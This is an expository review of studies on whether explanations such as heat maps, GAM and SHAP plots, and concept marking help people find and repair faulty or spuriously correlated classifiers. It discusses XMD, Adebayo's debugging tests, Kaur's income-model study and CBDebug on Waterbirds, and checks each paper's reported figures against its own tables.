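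They also cite evidence that people concentrate on the few features that surprise them most and aren't good at setting exact weights. This favours simpler choices, such as keeping or removing a word, over EluciDebug's movable bars. The review recommends combining feedback from several people, which would also limit the damage if one of them removed a useful word.

### XMD and its 18%

XMD offers such a simple choice for neural language models. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hate speech detector that reacts to the word "muslims" even in a sentence that distinguishes Muslims from terrorists. XMD scores each word's importance by how the model's output responds to it. The user can then click on a word, in one text or in a list of words from the whole dataset, and mark it for the model to ignore or pay attention to.

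A neural network has no single weight for a word that XMD could change, so it trains the network again with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\mathcal L_{\text{ER}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, and $\mathcal L_{\text{ER}}$ measures how far the words' importance scores are from the user's targets. The target is 0 for a word the model should ignore and 1 for a word it should use. If "muslims" has a score of 0.75 and the user rejects it, the squared difference is 0.56, and training reduces this difference by making the network less sensitive to the word. Like the monotonicity penalties for neural networks, this penalty encourages the desired behavior but doesn't guarantee it.

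Lee and colleagues report improvements of up to 18% on data unlike the training set. The baseline is BigBird, a pretrained language model, trained on the same texts without the penalty. For the task of telling positive from negative reviews, the results were:

| Test data | Baseline accuracy | Penalty on squared differences | Penalty on absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 93.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
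| Amazon products | 89.1% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Yelp restaurants | 89.0% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Films | 82.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

The largest gain is 12.5 percentage points, or 15% of the baseline's accuracy, so it is not 18% by either measure. That gain was on film reviews, and the training data were also sentences from film reviews.

The results for hate speech are mixed. Lee and colleagues trained the model with a penalty for relying on words for groups of people, and tested six variants that differed in the form of the penalty and the texts it applied to. Across three unfamiliar datasets, ten of the 18 results were better than the baseline and eight were worse. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.3%. Someone using XMD would need labelled examples from the new source to know which variant to choose.

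Lee and colleagues produced these figures without having anyone use XMD's explanations. For the reviews, they used words that people in an earlier project had marked as the reasons for each label. For hate speech, they used an existing list of group names. The experiments therefore show that information about words can improve a model, as the results for the weaker hockey and baseball classifier also did, but not that people can use the tool to find a model's faults.

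The only test of XMD with people measured how quickly two graduate students could mark important words in 50 texts. They took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and 110 seconds without it. Lee and colleagues don't compare marking words with spending the same time labelling more texts, which was the better option for EluciDebug's users once the classifier could use every word.

### Instructions in plain language

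People can tell a large language model what they want without changing any weights. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people who weren't programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Each participant first labelled 100 comments to test their own filters against. They then had up to 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing rules and writing instructions for a language model.

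Instructions generally produced the best filters, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But these filters often stopped improving within the first five minutes. To improve them further, participants pasted misclassified comments into their instructions or wrote the instructions like rules. Newer language models may follow subtle preferences better than the one in this experiment. But the instructions contain only what the user asked for, so when a filter keeps making the same mistake, the user can't tell from them how the model is interpreting a particular phrase.

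## Experiments on whether people find faulty models from explanations

The experiments with XMD did not test whether people can find a fault from explanations. To test that, researchers need models with known faults, so they usually plant the faults themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Their explanations were heat maps, which colour each pixel according to its attribution.

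### Four planted faults

The first fault was reliance on a spurious background. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm the fault, they showed the network pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals, and it labelled 97% of them "bird" or "dog" according to the background.

They compared heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks the whole background and none of the animal. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of a method called SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 in a second comparison, but it used a standard that was partly each method's own heat map of the empty background. A high score there mostly means that adding an animal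 changed the map very little.

For the second fault, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. Heat maps did not reveal these images. A mislabelled dog's heat map looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label for that dog, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. This is not very surprising, since the dog's head may matter under either label. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the model's predictions, were more promising. In a small test with 50 mislabelled images, an inspector would have had to check an average of 11% of the training data to reach one.

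For the third fault, the researchers took a network trained on a large collection of photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. This made the predictions meaningless, so the heat maps should have changed, but with several methods they hardly did until the random weights reached the lower layers.

Finally, they gave networks unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. With the simplest method, this network's heat maps had a similarity of 0.7 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels by importance were unrelated (correlation 0.001). Someone looking at the maps could easily think the network recognized the clothing.

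### Why some heat maps ignore the upper layers

The methods that failed the random-weights test include Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet. They start with a relevance score at the network's output and pass it back through the layers to the pixels, and their rules for doing so mostly add up positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Leon Sixt and colleagues that explains the result. If $C_1,\dots,C_L$ are the matrices that pass relevance down through $L$ layers, then with enough layers

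$$r_{\text{pixels}}=C_1C_2\cdots C_L\,r_{\text{top}}\approx u\,(v^{\top}r_{\text{top}}).$$

Here $r_{\text{top}}$ is the relevance that arrives from the upper layers, $u$ is a fixed pattern over the pixels and $v^{\top}r_{\text{top}}$ is a single number. The relevance from the upper layers therefore changes only the strength of the pattern over the pixels. Software rescales heat maps before displaying them, which removes this difference too.

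A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose each layer has two units with relevance $a$ and $b$, and passes $3a+b$ to the first unit below and $2a+2b$ to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, it goes from (1, 0) to (3, 2), (11, 10) and (43, 42). If it all starts at the second, it goes from (0, 1) to (1, 2), (5, 6) and (21, 22). After three layers, the first pixel has 51% of the relevance in one case and 49% in the other. When a method also passes on negative contributions, they can cancel positive ones, and the result can still depend on where the relevance started.

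These methods can therefore produce a convincing heat map for a network whose top layers are random. In practice the risk is limited. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that such a network also makes wrong predictions, so an ordinary accuracy check would reveal the fault.

### Fifty-four quality testers

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a start-up that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw photos of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason for their rating, either from a list or in their own words.

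Participants judged a sound model and four faulty ones. One faulty model had a random top layer, and another was tested on dog breeds that were not in its training data. A third was trained on entirely random labels, a much more severe fault than the 10% of wrong labels in the earlier test. The fourth was trained on photos in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees.

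The heat maps came from three methods. Gradient measures how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The median ratings for three of the models were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
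| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels, with a random top layer, and given images of unknown breeds. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions and rarely mentioned the heat maps. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said its heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it.

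Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely primarily on predictions. But that is sensible when a model calls a pug a beagle, and three of the four faults produced errors like this. The background model is a better test of the heat maps because its predictions were right. Its average rating was 2.35 with Gradient, compared with 3.88 for the sound model, and 1.98 with SmoothGrad, compared with 3.77. But with Integrated Gradients, it got a slightly higher rating than the sound model, 3.05 compared with 2.81.

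One reason may be that Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's total by its difference from the blank image. If the blank image is black, as it often is, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, even when they belong to a black dog that the model recognises correctly.

Two of the three methods may therefore have helped people notice the fault. The experiment can't confirm this because everyone saw heat maps. The repeated backgrounds were also visible in the photos, so people might have distrusted the model without any explanation.

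### Faults that the inspector doesn't suspect

Someone inspecting a model usually doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and isn't told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

In this follow-up to the 2020 study, the researchers added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the tagged class, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

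When a faulty network classified a tagged image, the heat maps mostly highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map was between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the method and the data. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps largely missed that fault even in images with a blurred background.

Images without the tag are harder to learn from. On these, the researchers compared heat maps from faulty and sound networks and found similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the fault changed the maps. But the engineer has no sound copy of her network to compare it with, so she can't tell that its maps are unusual.

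The heat maps also raised false alarms. When networks that did not rely on the tag classified tagged images, the maps resembled one that highlights only the tag, with similarities from 0.41 to 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. A better test is to add or remove the tag and run the network again, just as one can check a suspicious curve by changing one feature. This test doesn't require a heat map, but someone has to suspect the tag first.

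The follow-up also tested TCAV, a method in which the user collects example images of a concept and measures how strongly a class depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the results showed no sign of a problem.

Then 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale as before. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. This time, one group saw no explanations. The table shows the median ratings.

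| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the fault is unknown. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep a faulty model off the market, but these two methods did lower the rating of only the faulty model. Influential training images lowered both ratings, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

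The warning alone didn't help either. People who got it but saw no explanations rated the sound model 3 and the faulty one 4.

### Information that people can't see

Explanations may contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by using a classifier instead of human inspectors. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty network, and tested it on networks it had not seen.

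The classifier was right for 72 to 83% of heat maps and 80 to 89% of explanations based on influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It even did well on some images without the artefact. If an image belonged to the class that normally had the artefact, the classifier identified the faulty networks from heat maps 84 to 90% of the time.

Cardozo and colleagues also question the similarity scores in the follow-up. They made artificial heat maps of pure noise, which still scored 0.965 on the measure of how well a method reveals a known artefact, close to the perfect map's 1.0. Their own classifier was right only 51% of the time with the noise, as it should be, because the noise contains no information about the network.

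The result doesn't show that a program could have helped the engineer with the X-rays, because the classifier learned from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks for each artefact. Someone had already identified the fault and reproduced it many times. Cardozo and colleagues don't test whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a network that relies on squares.

### A spike at age 38

Heat maps are a different kind of explanation from the curves in the medical and credit models. The closest evidence on curves comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for problems in a model of people's incomes. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP plots of a model built from many decision trees. Rich Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia model, was one of the researchers.

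The main planted fault resembles the one in the diabetes model. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. Because only high earners got the average value, the effect of age has a spike at 38 instead of a dip.

The researchers asked every participant about the relationship between age and income, and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Even so, only four of the 11 noticed the problem. One GAM user saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran extra tests on the data, found that they agreed with the plot and gave the maximum confidence rating. But this agreement didn't show that the model was sound, because the fault was in the data.

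The participants did better on a question they could answer from general knowledge. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. People who saw GAM plots read them more accurately than people who saw SHAP plots, felt more confident about them and found the task less tiring. Few in either group understood exactly what the plots showed. For the plots of single features, only 1.9% accurately described what the score on the axis meant, and nearly half misunderstood it.

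The researchers also showed manipulated explanations to about half of the respondents, making the least important features appear the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, especially if they saw GAM plots, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents considered the model more or less ready. Respondents with more experience of machine learning read the plots better and were more cautious.

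Some of the over-trust came from the tools' reputation: one participant assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The setting may also have contributed, because people who rate a stranger's model for a gift card have less reason to look for faults than a team whose patients depend on it. The comparison between GAMs and SHAP is imperfect because the two tools explained different models, though the models had nearly the same accuracy.

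Practitioners seem to do better when they can choose their own explanations. Balayn and colleagues (2022), in *How Can Explainability Methods Be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, gave 18 machine learning practitioners an interactive prototype with several kinds of visual and textual explanations. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. They combined explanations in no standard order, both searching for particular things and browsing.

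### The order in which errors appear

If people see a model's good explanations first in a debugging session, they may also trust the model too much and miss later errors. An earlier experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found such an effect, but its participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the model.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this on 713 people with a fictitious face detector. Each blurred photo had a box that supposedly showed where the model had found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place.

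In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photos, 60% of which had a correct box. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. In all three groups, participants' boxes covered an average of 75 or 76% of the face.

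The clearest order effect was small. On difficult photos with a misplaced box, the average overlap with the model's box was 19% for people who had seen most of the errors early and 24% for the other two groups. Early errors apparently made people a little more sceptical, but their ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were about the same as the other groups' ratings.

In the second experiment, the other 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. The second session was identical for everyone. People who had seen a poor model in the first session agreed with the new one as often as people who had seen a good model. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

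This is reassuring for tools that ask people to correct explanations, although it doesn't show whether the corrections improve a model. The task was easier than most debugging in one respect, because everyone knows what a face looks like and where the box should go, while the engineer with the X-rays has no such standard. Even with faces, blur made a large difference. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photos but only 62% in difficult ones.

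### Examples for people without expertise

Typical examples can give people a standard for judging predictions when they don't have one. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 English speakers to check a model that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, using three training images of the predicted digit.

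For one group, the program chose the images most similar to the digit according to the network. This can hide an error, because a badly written 4 that the model mistook for a 5 will appear next to the 5s that look most like it. For the other group, the program chose images close to a typical example of the predicted digit. It built the typical example from the median value of each pixel and gave most weight to the parts of the image that were important to the model's prediction.

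The typical examples helped somewhat. People who saw them judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took 12.9 seconds per image instead of 15.7. They gave wrong predictions a lower rating, 2.49 out of 5 against 2.83, and rated correct predictions about the same. They didn't trust the system more than the other group did, or find the explanations more helpful.

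Ford and Keane didn't include a group without examples, so their experiment shows that one choice of examples is better than another, not how much examples help. It also tested whether people can recognise a wrong prediction, but a model that relies on a spurious background makes correct predictions as long as the background is there, and typical examples with the same background might make the model look more convincing.

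### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

These experiments measure different things, including ratings, corrections and confidence, so their results are hard to compare. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a common measure, which is how much an explanation improves a decision. To use it, researchers must specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that matters, and the payoff for each action under each possible value of that fact.

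They use the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. Doing the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores, say, 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without information about individual patients, the best policy is to do no biopsies, for an average score of 0.5. Now suppose X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. Doing biopsies only in the first group gives an average score of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

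The difference of 0.1 is the most that anyone could gain from the X-rays, with or without an explanation. In general it is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb E\big[u(a,s)\mid x\big]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb E\big[u(a,s)\big],$$

where $x$ is the information about a case, $a$ the action, $s$ the unknown fact and $u$ the payoff. An experiment can then measure the average score with and without the explanation. If doctors score 0.53 without heat maps and 0.56 with them, the heat maps are worth 0.03, or 30% of the possible gain. Researchers can also estimate beforehand how much useful information people's own decisions leave unused. If little remains, even a good explanation can't help much.

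Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is calculated from those two things. In that setting, explanations can help people only because people overlook information. But the proof assumes a fixed way of calculating the explanation. A faulty model and a sound one can make the same prediction but have different heat maps, so a heat map can give even an ideal inspector new information about which model they have.

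They applied the measure to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so most of the benefit didn't come from what the real heat maps showed about the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or follow the model more often. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's own judgements already contained nearly all the information that the explanations could add.

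This agrees with a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI assistance. The meta-analysis covers 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations.

Guo and colleagues also tried a task closer to debugging, telling whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed the model's internal features that mattered most to its output. Listing one feature didn't improve accuracy, listing three raised it by 2 percentage points, and listing five raised it by 4. But another language model, Qwen3-14B, did the task, so this isn't evidence about people.

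Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues specified payoffs or the likely number of faulty models. A rating of 3 might lead a cautious company to reject the model and a careless one to sell it. An experiment that asked people to accept or reject each model, and paid them for being right, would be easier to interpret.

### The defence of explanations

People who find explanations useful can object that planted faults are artificial. Idahl and colleagues agree, and cite an experiment that inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. The insertions made the sentences ungrammatical, so a reader could notice the fault without an explanation.

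Removing every negative review that contained "movie" from the training data created a more natural fault. The model learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy on test reviews containing it fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

But natural faults may well be harder to find than artificial ones, so artificial faults don't necessarily put explanations at a disadvantage. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected, so an inspector who picked reviews at random would have to read about 90 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing one that contains the word. Idahl and colleagues criticise experiments that show people only cases with the fault, because this makes explanations look more useful than they are.

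Many participants also lacked domain knowledge. The data scientists in Kaur's first study rated their familiarity with the income data at 2 out of 7. Someone who works with census records might have recognised 38 as the average age at once. But the evidence that expertise would solve the problem is weak. Kaur's survey found that experience with machine learning helps, rather than knowledge of the subject, and the clinicians who chose between SHAP charts of survival models did no better than chance.

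Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 study that participants in the dog experiments could easily recognise wrong breeds, so they had little need for the heat maps. People might pay more attention to explanations when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

The argument most relevant to monotonicity is that a curve is easier to check than a heat map when people know which direction the curve should go. A heat map shows which pixels are important, but the viewer has to decide what they represent and whether the model should use them.

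This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kaur's respondents read GAM curves better than SHAP plots, but none of these experiments compares curves with heat maps. Most of the 11 data scientists missed the spike at 38, though nobody had told them what shape to expect. The TCAV results suggest that naming a suspicion in advance helps, since only people who had been warned and could test for the signal rejected the faulty model.

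A program such as Automated Dependence Plots could also reduce the over-trust that Kaur and colleagues observed, because it measures violations of a stated rule instead of leaving people to judge the curves by eye.

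## Image classifiers retrained after people mark spurious concepts

Researchers often use the Waterbirds dataset to test repairs for classifiers that rely on image backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are in front of a lake or the sea and 95% of landbirds are in front of a forest, so a classifier can label most of these images correctly from the background alone. In the test images, half of each kind of bird is on water and half is on land.

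The dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy within the group where the model does worst. The group sizes below are real and the accuracies are invented:

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% |

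Weighting each group by its number of training images gives an average accuracy of 96.9%, while worst-group accuracy is 60%. The average would still be 96.2% if the model got every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues got similar results with ordinary training, 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

### A penalty on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed an early remedy. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, such as the pixels of a hospital tag, and training then makes the network less sensitive to them by minimising

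$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d\in M_n}\Big(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad s_n=\sum_k\log p_{nk}.$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. In the second term, $M_n$ is the set of inputs that the person marked as irrelevant in case $n$, and $s_n$ is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities $p_{nk}$ of all classes $k$. The derivative measures how much this sum changes when a marked input $x_{nd}$ changes slightly. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, a common guard against overfitting. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

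Ross and colleagues found that penalizing the derivatives of log probabilities worked better than penalizing those of the probabilities themselves, probably because the latter penalty nearly vanishes when the model is confident. Suppose a two-class model is 99% sure of its answer and a marked input has a weight of 3 in the log-odds. The derivative of the probability with respect to that input is 0.99 × 0.01 × 3, or about 0.03. The derivative of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2 × 0.99) × 3, or −2.94, so the penalty still applies.

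One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade identifies the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on the same digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored accuracy to the level without squares.

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out images contain the same squares, so a network that uses them scores better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. If $\lambda_1$ is much higher, the prediction error has almost no effect on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

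When nobody knows what to mark, they suggest training a series of networks, each penalised for using the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, and having an expert choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the first penalised network matched the accuracy achieved without the squares, but some later ones went back to using the squares.

### Marking concepts instead of pixels

Marking pixels is slow, and the marks for one image don't carry over to the next. With a concept bottleneck model, a person can mark a spurious concept once for the whole dataset. The model first scores an image for a set of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the class from these scores alone, usually with a weighted sum.

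In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) worked with two such models. PIP-Net finds between 100 and 200 concepts by itself and displays each as a set of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM starts from a long list of phrases and uses about 10 to 30 of them. It scores the phrases with CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image.

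Six computer science graduate students marked the spurious concepts for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photos in which an indoor or outdoor setting is the spurious feature. They saw the ten patches that best matched each concept for PIP-Net and the phrases for Post-hoc CBM.

Two students judged each trained model. For PIP-Net, they agreed on 97.9% of the Waterbirds concepts and 82.4% of the MetaShift ones. For Post-hoc CBM, they agreed on only 51.4% and 44.8%. Their instructions were to mark concepts that weren't about the animal, and included wolves and snow as an example to explain spurious features. The sessions therefore test how well a repair works once people know what to look for, and provide little evidence about whether they would notice a fault they didn't already know about.

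### Why deleting a concept may not be enough

The simplest fix is to set the weights of the marked concepts to zero. But the remaining concepts may carry the same information, and the model may never have learned to use the relevant ones. Zeroing these weights lowered Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 13.9%, because the model uses so few concepts. PIP-Net uses many more, and its accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4%.

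Retraining on the same images doesn't solve the problem either, because the background still predicts the bird. The five most important concepts for landbirds in Post-hoc CBM originally included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" was among the top five, and bamboo forest is one of the two land backgrounds in Waterbirds.

A penalty on the marked concepts can fail in the same way. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical task where half of the positive images contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle, but all of the positive training images also contain a yellow square. The model can learn two concepts per class. If it learns the square as concept 1 and a person forbids concept 1, it can learn the square again as concept 2 and still classify every training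 image correctly.

### Making the marked concepts uninformative

The retraining method of Enouen and Galhotra, called CBDebug, changes the training data so that the marked concepts no longer help to predict the class. It has four steps:

1. Score every training image for the marked concepts. An image with a high score for "forest" probably has a land background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
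2. Make a copy of these scores in which the class labels are randomly shuffled. In the copy, the scores have no connection with the class. Train a small classifier to tell the original pairs of scores and labels from the shuffled ones, and give each image the weight $u=\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that its pair comes from the shuffled copy.
3. Alter images with low weights, which are mostly birds on their usual background. For PIP-Net, the program pastes in patches that show marked concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of one, so a waterbird on a lake might get a faint bamboo forest. The label stays the same.
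4. Retrain the model on the weighted and altered images. This changes the whole of PIP-Net but only the final weighted sum of Post-hoc CBM.

Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 74% of all images have a land background, so shuffling would produce about 825 waterbirds on land instead of 56. If the marked concepts identified the background perfectly, the second step would give each of those 56 images a weight of 825/56, or 14.7. The last column gives the average weights from one student's session.

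| Group | Images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |

With the ideal weights, 74% of both waterbirds and landbirds would be on land, so the background would not help predict the kind of bird. The actual weights give 39% of waterbirds and 88% of landbirds on land, compared with 5% and 95% originally. The link is much weaker, but the background still helps prediction, which is one reason to alter images as well.

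### Results from the six sessions

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the students' sessions:

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
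| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best in every column. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises PIP-Net for reacting to marked patches, left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged.

The largest gain, 26 points, is also the least certain. Its standard deviation across sessions was 16 points, and Enouen and Galhotra warn that Post-hoc CBM's results depend heavily on chance in training. The original model was also very poor, with an average accuracy of 63.5% on Waterbirds. A model that always predicted "landbird" would probably do better, since 77% of the training images show landbirds. For this model, the weights alone worked slightly better than the full method, with 55.6% accuracy in the worst group.

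### A language model in place of the students

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the experiment on Post-hoc CBM with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. The prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical part of the object and is linked to the label only through bias in the data. After CBDebug, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about as good as with the students, given how much the results vary.

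Automatic feedback made it easy to try two more datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On images of skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58, which is only a little better than guessing. The repaired model would therefore still be useless for diagnosis.

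GPT-3.5-turbo judged each phrase from its wording and a description of the task, so someone could judge the full list of phrases the same way before training, without any explanation of the model. The students' work on PIP-Net is better evidence for debugging through explanations, because nobody can know which patches that model has learned without looking at them.

### When test images share the fault

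A repair can raise measured accuracy only if the test data include cases where the spurious feature misleads the classifier. Waterbirds and Decoy MNIST include many such cases by design, but ordinary photo collections may have few.

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, used 1,830 photos to train networks to classify a person as male or female. Networks trained for this task can learn to rely on objects in the background. They tried 22 combinations of Ross's penalty and extra training images with altered backgrounds. The ordinary network was 74.6% accurate, and 20 of the 22 variants did worse. The best variant was 75.4% accurate, which means it classified about two more photos correctly in a test set of 257.

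The heat maps did shift towards the person. In one variant, their overlap with the person's outline rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. This network may have stopped relying on background shortcuts that also work on the test photos, or it may have become worse at the task. Telling which would require photos in which the background suggests the wrong answer.

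The researchers took the outlines from the dataset and treated everything outside them as marked, so no users took part. Because the outlines include clothing, this feedback couldn't reduce the network's reliance on stereotypes about clothes.

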